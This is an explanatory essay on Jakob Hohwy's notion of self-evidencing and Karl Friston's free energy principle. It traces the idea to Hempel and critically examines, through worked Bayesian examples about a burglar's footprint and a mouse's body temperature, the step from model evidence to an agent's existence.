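# Self-Evidencing: Agents That Gather Evidence for Their Own Existence

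## What self-evidencing means and where the idea came from

A mouse keeps its body at about 37 degrees Celsius in summer and winter. It expects to be warm, in the sense that its nervous system treats warmth as normal and cold as unusual. When it feels warm, it can attribute the feeling to being in the nest with its littermates. When it feels cold, it moves until it feels warm again.

Self-evidencing is one way to describe what the mouse is doing. In *The self-evidencing agent* (2026), the philosopher Jakob Hohwy uses the word for cases where a model of the world explains observations that then count as evidence for the model. The mouse's model covers the mouse as well as its surroundings, and according to it, a creature of this kind is usually warm. Every warm moment that the model explains is evidence for it, and the mouse brings about more such moments by leaving the cold. If the mouse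 stays too cold for too long, it dies and the model no longer describes anything. The general thesis is that an agent stays in existence by gathering evidence, through perception and action, for the model that describes it.

### The basic terms

The model is a generative model, meaning a probability model of hidden causes and the observations they produce. The mouse's location is a hidden state because the mouse never observes it directly. It must use signals from its skin to infer whether it is in the nest.

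Suppose the model gives the mouse an 80% chance of being in the nest, where warmth is 90% likely, and a 20% chance of being outside, where warmth is 20% likely. Averaged over the two places, the probability of warmth is 76%. This is the model evidence, the probability a model gives to an observation after averaging over all the hidden states that might have produced it. A rival model with the same warmth probabilities but only a 20% chance of being in the nest gives warmth a probability of 34%. One warm reading therefore favours the first model by more than two to one.

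Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to an observation, so for a given model, lower surprisal means higher model evidence. Cold, with a probability of 0.24 under the nest model, has the higher surprisal. Most of the literature calls this quantity "surprise", in a technical sense unrelated to being startled.

Prediction error is the gap between the input a model predicts and the input that arrives. Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing brain*, introduces it with elementary statistics. The model is the mean of some samples, and its error is measured by squaring each sample's distance from the mean and adding the results. A large total means that the model is a poor guide to the next sample. How large is too large depends on the noise, because a model shouldn't be revised to fit every fluctuation in a noisy signal. Precision is the reliability assigned to a signal, formally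 the inverse of its variance. A reading from a numb paw has low precision, so the mouse should give it less weight. In the theory of the brain that Hohwy adopts, attention is the process of giving more weight to the errors that the brain expects to be precise.

An agent can get rid of a prediction error by changing its prediction or by changing its input. Hohwy compares this to scientists, who can respond to a mismatch between data and hypothesis by adjusting the hypothesis or by collecting different data, with better controls or by intervening. The mouse that feels cold can conclude that it has strayed from the nest, which changes its estimate of the hidden state, or it can walk back, which changes the input. Walking back is an example of active inference, which means acting so that observations come to match predictions. In recent work, the term also covers choosing whole plans by how much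 uncertainty about future outcomes they would remove.

No animal can calculate surprisal directly. As Hohwy explains in *Conscious self-evidencing*, an animal would need to know in advance which states it is supposed to occupy, out of an indefinite number of possible ones. The substitute is variational free energy, which the system can compute from its own model and input. Free energy is never smaller than surprisal, so keeping it low keeps surprisal low. Introductions often simplify it to the long-run average of prediction error. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is the claim that systems which persist in their characteristic states can be described as minimizing free energy.

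All of this assumes a boundary between the system and the rest of the world. A Markov blanket is a statistical version of that boundary. It is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of the system independent of the outside. For the mouse, these variables might be the states of its sense organs and muscles. If we knew those states, learning about the snow outside would give us no further information about what is going on inside the mouse. Researchers disagree about where the boundary falls in a real animal.

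### Where the term came from

Hohwy traces the idea that perception is a kind of inference to al Haytham, Kant and Helmholtz. The word "self-evidencing" has a separate origin in the philosophy of science. Carl Hempel used it in 1965 for an explanation whose supporting evidence must include the event it explains.

Friston arrived at a similar pattern from statistics and neuroscience. His principle began as a computational theory of how the cortex responds to stimulation and grew into a theory of the whole brain. In his abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), the philosopher Maxwell Ramstead says it has since reached fields including narrative psychology, immunology and artificial intelligence, though he concedes that it has polarized people and in some respects has yet to live up to the hype. In 2010 Friston wrote, in a passage that Hohwy quotes, that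 "minimizing surprise is the same as maximizing the sensory evidence for an agent's existence", provided we regard the agent as a model of its world. Without that condition, the mathematics covers only the evidence for a model, not the evidence for an agent's existence.

Hohwy combined Hempel's word with Friston's remark. He had already written *The Predictive Mind* (2013), which Wiese's (2014) review calls the first monograph on the philosophical significance of prediction error minimization. "The Self-Evidencing Brain" followed in *Noûs*, online in 2014 and in print in 2016, so citations give either year. MIT Press published the book-length treatment, *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, in February 2026. In an endorsement that booksellers print with the book, Friston credits Hohwy with having "socialized" the notion. Friston's description fits the history, since he had the equation before Hohwy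 gave it a name that philosophers could debate.

### Three claims under one name

People who write about self-evidencing often run together three claims that need different kinds of support.

The most modest claim is that the brain runs a hierarchical generative model and perceives, attends and acts by reducing prediction error. This is an empirical hypothesis, so experiments can provide evidence for or against it. It could be true of mammals but not of jellyfish, and if it is true, natural selection presumably played a role. In what Hohwy calls the "low road", researchers apply the framework to one phenomenon after another, and each successful explanation adds support for it.

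A much wider claim is that any system that maintains itself, with or without a brain, can be described as minimizing free energy and so as maximizing the evidence for a model. Hohwy likens the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics. A physicist can calculate the path of a thrown ball by finding the one along which a quantity called the action is stationary, without supposing that the ball does this calculation. Such a principle may or may not apply to a given system under a given description, but it is not a law of nature that observations could gradually confirm. Observations can test what Hohwy calls process theories, which state how a particular brain, body or machine does the minimizing. He also points out that, on this view, it makes no sense to ask why some organisms evolved self-evidencing and others did not.

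The boldest claim is that, for an agent, to exist just is to self-evidence. Hohwy's book argues for describing the existence of biological agents this way, and he equates the agent with its overall internal model on the ground that, if the agent exists, it must be a self-evidencing model. But every mouse that exists must also have a mass, and being a mouse doesn't consist in having one. Even if every self-maintaining thing can be described as gathering evidence for a model, we need a further argument to show that its existence consists in doing so. A critic could accept the description and still hold that the mouse exists because it metabolizes.

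A brain-imaging study that finds prediction errors in the visual cortex supports the claim about brains but not the claim about existence. The free energy principle might also describe every living thing even if brains use a quite different algorithm. Hohwy's early wording obscures this distinction. In the *Noûs* paper, he treats "prediction error minimization" and "the free-energy principle" as two names for one theory about the brain. His later work improves on this by separating principles from process theories.

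### What the "self" is

Hohwy is explicit that the "self" in "self-evidencing" refers in the first instance to a circle in which a model explains an observation that then becomes evidence for the model. The prefix works more as it does in "self-winding watch", so self-evidencing doesn't require reflecting on who one is. The mouse's warmth counts as evidence even if the mouse never thinks "I exist".

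Hohwy equates the agent with its whole model, which covers the weather and other people as well as the self. On his account, what we ordinarily call the self is only the part of the model that represents those causes of our observations that originate within us. If I hear my own voice, for example, the model has to represent me as the source.

In *Conscious self-evidencing*, Hohwy argues that if all self-organising systems self-evidence, and some of them are not conscious, then self-evidencing is not enough for consciousness. He considers the alternative that every self-evidencing system is conscious, which he calls "biopsychism", but rejects it as unworkable. He argues that it is very hard to get from a thin, ubiquitous proto-consciousness to familiar human consciousness without adding structure, such as specific brain processes, and that the added structure then provides the whole explanation.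 He instead looks for particular ways of self-evidencing that might explain particular features of experience, such as its flow or its first-person perspective.

### From the brain to existence

Hohwy's paper and his book share a key word but start from different places. In the *Noûs* paper, Hohwy says he will assume that brains work by minimizing prediction error and explore the consequences for how the mind relates to the world. He points only briefly to what he calls mounting evidence for the theory. He argues that if the brain knows its surroundings only as the hidden causes of its input, then the mind is shut in behind what he calls an evidentiary boundary. He uses this to argue against the view, then fashionable in cognitive science, that thinking extends into the body, its tools and its environment. Because the argument assumes the theory, it gives anyone who doubts the theory no reason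 to accept the conclusion.

The book drops that assumption and begins with existence. *Conscious self-evidencing*, which came between the earlier paper and the book, already outlines the reasoning. For a self-organising system, to exist is to be likely to occupy some states and unlikely to occupy others. The world keeps changing, so the system has to act to stay in its expected states, which is equivalent to avoiding surprising ones. It cannot assess surprise directly, but it can assess free energy, and by lowering free energy it raises the evidence for its model. None of this reasoning refers to neurons. Hohwy calls it the "high road" and says he develops it a priori, by conceptual analysis and mathematics. He is now more guarded about the brain theories than he was in the earlier paper, writing that the signs are promising but the empirical question is still unsettled.

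Hohwy has a further reason for starting so far back. An agent in the wild gets no labelled examples, so it must perceive and decide using its own resources. Hohwy calls such an agent self-supervised. He argues that any theory of mind that cannot be reconciled with self-evidencing will rely on unexplained help from outside the agent. For example, a theory of choice that assumes the agent has been given a correct table of values doesn't explain where the table came from. The demand for an explanation is fair, although evolution is an obvious candidate for some of the outside help, and Hohwy's earlier paper lists it among the things that shape a brain's prior expectations.

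The new starting point also reorders the psychology. In *The Predictive Mind*, Hohwy began with predictive coding, a scheme in which each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below and receives only the errors in return, and added attention and action afterwards. The later book starts with the control of precision within active inference, from which perception, attention and action follow. Hohwy's abstract for a talk in Melbourne, PhilEvents' *Self-evidencing agents* (2026), describes perception, belief updating and decision-making as abductive processes, or inferences to the best available explanation. The topics range far more widely than in the paper, including rationality, free will, value, consciousness and meaning in life. The book's agent is still alone behind its senses, in what Hohwy calls "profound epistemic solitude", though it is causally embedded in the world.

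The a priori method changes what could count against the theory. Hohwy thinks that self-evidencing, as a first-principles method, has the resources to withstand the various criticisms, and he leaves most of the replies to journal articles. He also grants that the case is "only as strong as each step of the a priori argument". Experimental evidence against predictive coding would have damaged the premise of the *Noûs* paper, but an opponent of the book has to find a faulty step in its argument.

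In May 2026, the International Society for the Philosophy of the Sciences of the Mind held a symposium on Hohwy's book and Kathryn Nave's *A Drive to Survive* (2025), announced on PhilEvents as the *ISPSM Double book symposium* (2026). Its topic was whether the free energy principle can illuminate the sort of being we are. Hohwy thinks it can, and describes a mind that represents the world from the inside. Nave disagrees, drawing on the enactivist tradition, which understands minds through the activity of living bodies in their surroundings. Hohwy recommends her book to his readers as a "comprehensive and detailed counterpart" to his own.

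## When an explanation is supported by the very thing it explains

An astronomer spreads a star's light into a spectrum and finds dark lines at certain wavelengths. She explains the lines by supposing that the star's atmosphere contains hydrogen, helium and calcium, whose atoms absorb light at those wavelengths. If a colleague asks how she knows that the star contains calcium, her only evidence may be the lines. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel called explanations like hers self-evidencing.

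In the kind of explanation Hempel had in mind, we deduce from general laws and particular facts that an event occurred. The explanation is self-evidencing if our knowledge that the event occurred is "an indispensable part of the only available evidential support" for one of the premises. Here that premise is the claim about the atmosphere. The astronomer has independent reasons to trust her spectroscope and her optics. She needs those reasons because the lines are evidence of calcium only given a theory that connects the two.

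Hohwy uses a different astronomical example, the red shift in the light of certain stars. The expansion of the universe is the best explanation of the red shift, and the red shift is a core part of our reason for believing in the expansion. He cites Hempel for this example, though Hempel's own passage on self-evidencing uses the absorption lines. Hempel also calls an explanation self-evidencing only if the event it explains is indispensable evidence for it when someone proposes it. Astronomers now have other evidence for the expansion, such as the microwave radiation that fills the sky, so the red shift explanation is less clearly self-evidencing than it once was.

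In a looser sense, one could call any explanation self-evidencing, because any event gives at least slight support to whatever explains it. Hempel mentions this use but declines to adopt it. Hohwy credits him with noticing that all explanations are self-evidencing to some degree. The looser sense suits Hohwy better, since a brain usually has several signals about the same question.

### Why Hempel saw no circle

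Hempel encountered these cases while defending his claim that anyone who had known the premises of an adequate explanation in time could have predicted the event. The philosopher Michael Scriven objected that we sometimes learn a premise only from the event itself. Suppose a bridge collapses, and investigators rule out an excessive load and external damage. They find metal fatigue, but only the collapse shows that the fatigue was bad enough to bring the bridge down.

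Hempel accepted the example but replied that it shows only a limit on what we happen to know beforehand. He added the case of a patient with skin cancer. Strong ultraviolet radiation often doesn't lead to skin cancer, so exposure alone cannot explain why the patient has it. A fuller explanation adds that the patient is sensitive to radiation, but the cancer may be the only evidence of that sensitivity. If doctors found a separate test for the sensitivity, they could establish it before any cancer appeared.

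To show that such explanations are not circular, Hempel distinguished between asking what produced the dark lines in a star's spectrum, given that they exist, and asking why we should believe they exist. The argument from calcium to the lines answers the first question well. It would be circular as an answer to the second, because the astronomer's reasons for believing in the calcium include the lines. The event doesn't explain itself either, because the premises describe the star's atmosphere and the laws of optics and don't include the statement that someone observed the lines.

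Hempel conceded that a self-evidencing explanation may rest on a poorly supported premise, but the premise can also be well supported. If the background theory implies that certain spectral lines appear only when certain elements are present, then the lines are very strong evidence for those elements. The strength of the evidence depends on what else could have produced the event, and Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate it.

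### A footprint in the snow

In his book on inference to the best explanation, the philosopher Peter Lipton discusses someone who sees oddly shaped tracks in the snow and concludes that a person on snowshoes has passed. Hohwy adapts one of Lipton's examples into a crime story. A householder sees a footprint in the snow one morning and decides that the best explanation is a burglar. If asked for evidence of a burglar, he can properly cite the footprint. Hohwy calls this pattern the explanatory-evidentiary circle, in which the event that a hypothesis explains is also evidence for that hypothesis.

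Suppose that burglars visit on 2% of nights and leave a footprint under the window on 90% of their visits. On nights without a burglar, there is a 1% chance that someone else leaves one. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a burglar after the householder has seen the footprint:

(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.0278 ≈ 0.65

The footprint raises the probability of a burglar from 2% to 65%. The two halves of the circle correspond to different probabilities. The probability of the footprint given a burglar is 90%, which measures how well a burglar would explain the footprint. The probability of a burglar given the footprint is 65%. The householder starts the calculation already knowing that there is a footprint, so the result doesn't make him more certain of it.

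### A hoax

Now suppose a neighbour who has not seen the snow doubts that there was a footprint. The householder can't settle the doubt by replying that there was probably a burglar and that burglars leave footprints, because he inferred the burglar from the footprint. Without assuming the footprint, the probability of a burglar is 2% and the probability of a footprint is under 3%. If he uses his new figure of 65% for the burglar, the probability of a footprint rises to about 59%, but the increase comes entirely from circular reasoning.

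In Hohwy's version, someone suggests that hoaxers made the footprint to trick people into believing in burglars. This raises a doubt about who made the footprint, although Hohwy presents it as a doubt about whether the evidence occurred. The mark in the snow is real either way, so we can add the hoaxers to the calculation as a rival hypothesis, assuming they are as common as burglars and just as likely to leave a print.

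| Hypothesis | Probability before looking | Probability of a footprint if true | Probability after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar | 2% | 90% | 39% |
| Hoaxer | 2% | 90% | 39% |
| Neither | 96% | 1% | 21% |

The footprint makes both the burglar and the hoaxer more probable, but it does not favor one over the other. The householder cannot dismiss the hoaxer by saying that a burglar probably made the print, because he estimated that probability without considering hoaxers.

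The householder can look for independent evidence. Suppose he finds a forced lock, which burglars leave half the time and which otherwise turns up on one night in two hundred. The probability of a burglar is now about 98%. Hohwy agrees that such evidence answers the doubt, and that the householder cannot resolve it otherwise.

### From the householder to the brain

Hohwy first replaces Hempel's deductions with inference to the best explanation. He treats this as Bayesian inference, so the best hypothesis is the one with the highest probability given the evidence. In the brain, an input that the current model failed to predict corresponds to the footprint. Hohwy thinks self-evidencing is much the same under both conceptions of explanation. That seems right as far as evidence goes, since the footprint calculation involved no deduction.

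It is less obvious that the brain's hypotheses explain anything. Hempel discusses the small white spots that appear inside the cheeks early in measles. They predict a fever well, but we would hesitate to say that a patient has a fever because of the spots. A brain could likewise reduce its prediction errors by tracking signs, without representing what causes what. Hohwy's account avoids this problem by giving the brain a generative model, which by definition describes causes. Whether real brains contain such a model is an empirical question that good prediction alone doesn't answer.

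In a footnote, Hohwy next moves from single hypotheses to the model that generates them. "There was a burglar last night" is a hypothesis. The householder's model is the whole set of probabilities, including how often burglars come and how often they leave prints. Its model evidence is the probability of the footprint under that model, which is 0.0278, the bottom line of the calculation above. A model for a rougher neighbourhood, where burglars come on 20% of nights and everything else is the same, has a model evidence of 0.188. The footprint makes a burglar much more probable according to the householder's model, but it also favours the model for the rougher neighbourhood over his by nearly seven to one. A hypothesis can therefore gain support from an event that counts against the model it belongs to.

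This is a problem for Hohwy's claim that a model maximizes the evidence for itself as it explains away surprising input. Once the model and the footprint are fixed, the model evidence stays at 0.0278 however long the householder thinks. When a system infers the causes of its input more accurately, it lowers its free energy by narrowing the gap between free energy and surprisal, but the surprisal doesn't change. To raise the model evidence, the system has to change the model by learning or change the input by acting.

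A brain can often check one sense against another, much as the householder could inspect the lock. The mouse that feels warm, for example, can also smell its littermates. But Hohwy argues that once we take all of the sensory input together, no independent evidence is left, because we would have to get outside our own brains to find any. Hempel's patient was waiting for a better test, whereas on Hohwy's account no test could free the whole brain from its dependence on the input it explains. He concludes that a Bayesian brain cannot rule out that a scientist is feeding it false signals, and he builds on this to argue for an evidentiary boundary around the mind.

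Novoa Toledo (2017), in the review *Hohwy, Jakob. "The Self-Evidencing Brain." Nous 50.2 (2016)*, objects that the boundary is porous. He argues that the brain receives information from the world, so the facts constrain its representations, and that we needn't give up the objectivity of those representations as long as the two are causally linked. He is right that such a link can help make representations accurate. But it doesn't let the brain prove that they are, because the scientist's false signals would also have a cause, and the brain would have no way to tell that it was the wrong one.

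Hohwy's argument shows that the brain is in the same predicament as every other inquirer. The scientific community also has only its own evidence, and it couldn't answer a doubt about all of its observations at once either. The argument therefore doesn't show that the brain reasons badly.

### The charge of circularity

A harder objection is that the model determines both what the system expects and, through its estimates of precision, how much weight the system gives to each error. Whatever the system explains then counts in the model's favour. A householder obsessed with burglars could reason like this on any morning, taking a footprint as evidence that a burglar came and smooth snow as evidence that he covered his tracks.

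In the first chapter of his book, Hohwy himself asks how something so seemingly circular could lead to accurate beliefs. He replies that self-evidencing lies in a "comfortable and productive middle position between never being wrong and always being wrong". At one extreme, a model that supplied its own input would never encounter an error, while at the other, a model whose input had nothing to do with the world could be right only by luck. A self-evidencing system falls between these because it supplies the predictions, but the world partly determines the input.

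The reply works against the obsessed householder. If he looks out and finds smooth snow, the probability of a burglar falls from 2% to 0.2%. He could avoid this by changing his model so that burglars are no more likely than anyone else to leave a print, but then a footprint would no longer support the burglar hypothesis. A model's probabilities for "footprint" and "no footprint" must add up to one, so it can't make both likely and be sure of high model evidence whichever one he finds.

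The same constraint applies to precision. Suppose two models both predict a body temperature of 37 degrees, one with a typical error of half a degree and the other with a typical error of five degrees. If the errors follow a bell curve, a reading of 37.5 is about six times as probable under the more precise model, because the vaguer model spreads its probability over a much wider range of readings. The vaguer model does better only if the readings vary much more than the precise model predicts.

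The householder could still count the evidence twice. If he took 65% as his new starting point and applied Bayes' rule to the same footprint again, he would get 99.4%. This would be a mistake, because a footprint he has already taken into account is certain whether or not there was a burglar, so seeing it again can't favour either hypothesis. A second footprint, made on another night, would be new evidence.

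A less obvious version of this mistake in statistics is to choose a model because it fits the data, then count that fit as evidence for the model. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten, and we therefore propose that it lands heads 80% of the time. This model makes the sequence about seven times as probable as a fair coin does. A better comparison uses a model that leaves the bias open and averages over every possible value, which makes the sequence only about twice as probable as a fair coin does. Model evidence includes this averaging, so it protects against double counting as long as nobody adjusts the starting probabilities to fit the same data.

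Whether a brain meets that condition depends on how it learns. Hohwy says that experience, development and evolution shape the brain's prior expectations, and also that sensory input determines the model's parameters and then serves as evidence for the agent. Letting yesterday's input shape today's expectations is good Bayesian practice. But if the system uses today's input to set its expectations and then treats the same input as confirming them, it counts that input twice. A self-evidencing system doesn't have to make this mistake, but nothing in the definition rules it out.

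The middle position is also very wide, since it includes models that are wrong about nearly everything but open to correction. The burglar and hoaxer hypotheses predicted the footprint equally well, so success in predicting input doesn't guarantee the right account of its causes. Hohwy's examples of action add the risk that an agent will manufacture evidence instead of gathering it. The householder could go outside and make a footprint instead of walking to the window to look for one, and the calculation of model evidence wouldn't distinguish the two.

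### Evidence for a model and evidence for existence

None of this bears on Hohwy's last step, from the model to the agent. He says that the sensory input is indispensable evidence for the agent's existence because the agent would not exist if the input had not occurred. But something can be necessary for a thing to exist without being evidence that it exists. The householder's theory would not exist without the footprint, yet the footprint is evidence of a burglar, and nobody would cite it to prove that the householder has a theory.

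Model evidence is also not the probability that the model is true. That probability also depends on how plausible the model was beforehand and what its rivals are. A model in which a ghost leaves a footprint under the window every night gives the footprint a probability of 100%, about 36 times what the householder's model gives it. If the odds of such a ghost were one in a million to begin with, they are now about 36 in a million. So we still shouldn't believe in the ghost, even though its model has by far the highest evidence.

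The probability that an agent exists is yet another quantity. In the mouse's nest model, cold has a probability of 24%, but a cold mouse exists just as surely as a warm one, because a mouse that didn't exist would feel nothing. If the mouse could wonder whether it existed, any sensation, however surprising, would prove that it did. So the mouse doesn't need to seek unsurprising input to prove that it exists.

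Hohwy's phrase makes more sense from an outside observer's point of view. Suppose a biologist thinks the mouse in the nest is equally likely to be alive or dead. She expects a probe to read 37 degrees 95% of the time if the mouse is alive and 5% of the time if it is dead. A reading of 37 degrees then raises the probability that it is alive from 50% to 95%. This is real evidence for the mouse's existence, and it comes from the mouse being in its usual state. But she had to compare the hypothesis that the mouse is alive with the hypothesis that it is dead, and the mouse's model evidence contains no such comparison. The mouse's survival also doesn't depend on her evidence, since the mouse would go on living if the probe broke.

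This part of the charge still holds, because high model evidence doesn't make it probable that an agent exists, let alone keep it existing. A further premise could connect model evidence to existence, namely that a thing of this kind lasts only as long as it stays in the states its model makes probable. This is plausible for the mouse, which dies if it gets too cold. The free energy principle is an attempt to derive such a connection for anything that persists.

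## How staying alive is turned into gathering model evidence

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) argues that anything that exists must behave as if it were gathering evidence for a model. The paper starts from a thing's existence and asks what the thing must be doing, whereas biologists often ask what an organism must do in order to exist. Some steps in the argument are definitions, some are theorems, and others are assumptions that could be false of a real animal such as a mouse.

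### The states an animal is usually in

A mouse is alive in only a tiny fraction of the states its body could be in. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* describes a space of possible states with viable and lethal regions. If we come across a mouse, it will very probably be in a viable region, since it wouldn't last long in a lethal one.

In *Self-supervision, normativity and the free energy principle*, Hohwy (2020) defines existence for a self-organising system as tending to visit only a small share of its possible states. In his example, a system tends to visit only states 17 to 21 out of a huge number, so we are unlikely to find it in state 87. He allows that there might be other concepts of an organism's existence.

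*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) instead takes it as an axiom that the system has a steady state, meaning that the probabilities of its states don't change over time. A living thing needs a constant supply of energy to maintain a steady state. For a real mouse the axiom becomes an assumption, because a mouse grows and ages, and critics dispute whether living things satisfy it. Friston and colleagues also need to define where the system ends, and they use a Markov blanket to do this.

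### From usual states to low surprisal

The surprisal of a sensation is, by definition,

surprisal = −ln p(s | m)

Here s is the sensation, m is the model, and p(s | m) is the probability of the sensation under the model. The natural logarithm, ln, gives surprisal in units called nats. A sensation with a probability of 1 under the model has a surprisal of zero.

Suppose a system has 100 possible states. It spends 95% of its time in states 17 to 21, divided equally among them, and the other 5% spread evenly over the remaining 95 states. If we use these frequencies as the model, state 18 has a surprisal of 1.66 nats and state 87 has a surprisal of 7.55 nats. The system's average surprisal is 1.96 nats, compared with 4.61 for a system that spends equal time in all 100 states. This average is the entropy of the system's states, which measures how widely its time is spread across them. So low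 average surprisal follows mathematically from the system spending most of its time in a few states.

Hohwy concludes that existence implies minimizing surprise. The example shows only that surprisal stays low, not that it is minimized. Under the same model, the system could have lowered its average to 1.66 nats by never leaving states 17 to 21.

The argument also depends on two assumptions. *Generalised free energy and active inference* treats an average over time as equal to an average over many copies of the system, which holds at steady state if the system mixes well enough among its states. If half of all mice lived only in nests and the other half only in snow, half of them would be warm at any moment, but no mouse would spend half its time warm. The second assumption links the mouse's sensations to its actual condition. As *Embodied inference and spatial cognition* explains, keeping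 sensations within a narrow range does the same for the hidden states only if the sensations leave little uncertainty about those states. A mouse with numb skin could have very steady sensations while it froze.

### What "minimize" means in the physics

Friston and colleagues define "minimize" more exactly. They describe a system's states as drifting while random disturbances push them around. If the probabilities of the states stay constant, a theorem lets us divide the drift into two parts, plus a correction term that keeps the probabilities constant. One part moves the system towards more probable states, and so down the slope of surprisal. The other circulates it among equally probable states.

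For example, suppose a mouse's temperature follows a bell curve around 37 degrees with a variance of 0.25, and that random disturbances alone would add 0.1 to this variance every hour. For the bell curve to keep its shape, a mouse at 36 degrees must on average be warming by 0.2 degrees an hour. We can work this out without knowing whether the mouse shivers or huddles with its littermates. At steady state, the average surprisal stays constant because the disturbances raise it as fast as the drift back toward 37 degrees lowers it, so minimizing surprisal here means counteracting the disturbances.

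This is no reason to think the mouse calculates anything. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) calls self-evidencing a "gloss" on this drift. That description is accurate because a fall in surprisal is a rise in model evidence.

Hohwy's argument that a system must act, because the world keeps changing, doesn't depend on this physics. Hohwy separately assumes that the world keeps changing.

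### Why the mouse can't calculate its surprisal

When hidden states produce a sensation, the model evidence is a sum over those states:

p(s | m) = Σ p(s | h, m) × p(h | m)

Here h is a hidden state, such as being in a cold place, and Σ means adding up the results for every possible h. The prior, p(h | m), is the probability of h under the model before the sensation arrives. The term p(s | h, m) is the probability of the sensation if the hidden state is h.

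Consider a mouse that can be in only two places and can feel only comfortable or chilly. Its model gives a probability of 0.9 to the warm place and 0.1 to the cold place. Comfort has a probability of 0.8 in the warm place and 0.1 in the cold one. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from real mice. The evidence from a comfortable sensation is

(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.73

and the evidence from a chill is therefore 0.27. Comfort has a surprisal of 0.315 nats and chill has one of 1.309.

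This mouse could easily calculate its surprisal, but a realistic animal couldn't. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) point out in *The free energy principle for action and perception* that the number of calculations can grow exponentially with the number of hidden states. With 50 hidden causes that are each either present or absent, the sum has more than a quadrillion terms.

Hohwy's reason is that an animal would have to know in advance which states it is supposed to occupy, which amounts to knowing its own model. To know this, he says, it would have to average over an infinite number of copies of itself in all possible states. Free energy doesn't remove this difficulty, because its formula also contains the model. A mouse that didn't already embody the 0.9 and the 0.8 in some form couldn't calculate its free energy either. Hohwy says the system starts with an assumed model and improves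 it, but in a footnote he sets aside the distinction between improving beliefs under a given model and choosing among models. The bound on surprisal helps with improving beliefs, but a mouse that didn't know its own model would have to choose among models.

### A bound on surprisal

Variational free energy, F, replaces the difficult sum with one that involves the mouse's current beliefs:

F = Σ q(h) × ln [ q(h) / p(s, h | m) ]

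Here q(h) is the probability of a hidden state under the mouse's current beliefs, and p(s, h | m) is the probability of that hidden state and the sensation occurring together under the model. The system can keep the calculation manageable by using beliefs with a simple form, such as a bell curve.

Since p(s, h | m) equals p(h | s, m) × p(s | m), we can rewrite free energy as

F = −ln p(s | m) + D[ q(h) ‖ p(h | s, m) ]

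The first term is surprisal. The posterior, p(h | s, m), is the belief that Bayes' rule would give after the sensation, and it is "true" only according to the model. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. We calculate it by taking the logarithm of q divided by the posterior for each hidden state, then averaging the results, weighted by q. D is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match and is otherwise positive, so free energy can never be lower than surprisal.

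The system can't evaluate this divergence separately, as Buckley and colleagues point out, because the divergence depends on the true posterior, which the system can't evaluate. Hohwy mistakenly says at one point that it can. The system can evaluate only the total, F. Since surprisal doesn't depend on the beliefs, any change in belief that lowers F must bring the beliefs closer to the posterior.

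We can also divide the same quantity in another way:

F = D[ q(h) ‖ p(h | m) ] − Σ q(h) × ln p(s | h, m)

The divergence in this formula, called complexity, measures how far the mouse's beliefs have moved from the prior. The sum we subtract is accuracy, the average log probability of the sensation according to those beliefs. A system that minimizes free energy therefore explains its sensations as well as it can while changing its beliefs as little as possible.

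### The chilly mouse

The mouse now feels a chill. At first it is still 90% sure that it is in the warm place, but it then updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule. Finally it goes somewhere else, feels comfortable and updates again. For simplicity, the calculation uses the original prior for both sensations.

| Situation | Belief in warm place | Surprisal | Divergence from posterior | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
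|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chill, beliefs unchanged | 0.900 | 1.309 | 0.150 | 0 | −1.459 | 1.459 |
| Chill, beliefs updated | 0.667 | 1.309 | 0 | 0.201 | −1.108 | 1.309 |
| Comfort, beliefs updated | 0.986 | 0.315 | 0 | 0.063 | −0.252 | 0.315 |

The mouse lowers its free energy from 1.459 to 1.309 nats by updating its beliefs. Moving away from its prior adds 0.201 nats of complexity, but accuracy rises by 0.351 nats because the mouse now thinks it more likely that it is in the cold place, where a chill is expected. Free energy now equals surprisal, its lower bound, so only a change in what the mouse feels can reduce it further, to 0.315 nats.

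Free energy is complexity minus accuracy. Complexity doesn't depend on the sensation, so if the mouse's beliefs stay the same, action can lower free energy only by improving accuracy, which means making sensations fit those beliefs. This is risky if the beliefs are bad. Suppose a comfortable mouse is wrongly 90% sure that it is in the cold place. Its free energy is 3.85 nats. If it made itself chilly without changing its beliefs, its free energy would fall to 2.01, but its surprisal would rise from 0.315 to 1.309. If it updated its beliefs first, its free energy would fall to 0.315 and it would have no reason to seek the cold. Hohwy accordingly says that action needs perception to keep the bound on surprisal tight.

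Buckley and colleagues show how free energy becomes a matter of prediction errors. They assume that the mouse's beliefs form a narrow bell curve and that the noise in its sensations and surroundings also follows bell curves. If the skin simply registers the temperature, then apart from terms that stay constant here, free energy is

F = (s − μ)² / 2v + (μ − t)² / 2w

Here s is the reading from the skin, μ is the mouse's best estimate of the temperature, and t is the temperature its model expects. The variance v measures how noisy the reading is, and the variance w measures how much the model expects the temperature to vary. Suppose the reading is 35 degrees, the expected temperature is 37, and both variances are 1. If the mouse's estimate is 37, its free energy is 2. If it compromises on 36, its free energy is 1. If it warms its skin to 37 and updates its estimate to match, its free energy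 is zero.

In this version, the expected temperature works as a target. Buckley and colleagues say that such expectations in effect encode the organism's desires, and that the theory implicitly assumes these expectations help the organism survive, perhaps because of evolution. The formula itself would allow a mouse to expect 20 degrees and cool itself until it died.

### The agent as its own model

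The calculation gives evidence for the mouse only if we treat the mouse and its model as the same thing, and the notation makes this step easy to miss. Buckley and colleagues note that p(s) should be written p(s | m), then drop the m for convenience. In *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, m stands for an agent, so being in water is favourable for a fish but not for a bird. *Inference of affordances and active motor control in simulated agents* defines m as "the model or the living thing itself". Equating the living thing with its model is a stipulation that doesn't follow from any theorem about free energy.

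The stipulation means different things in different versions of the theory. Buckley and colleagues describe an organism whose brain encodes a model in its activity and connections. This is an empirical assumption that could be false of a jellyfish. Friston and colleagues instead use the steady-state probabilities as the generative model. These probabilities cover both the mouse and its environment, so the model is a pattern in how the two vary together. A mouse could fit this pattern without a description of the environment anywhere in its body.

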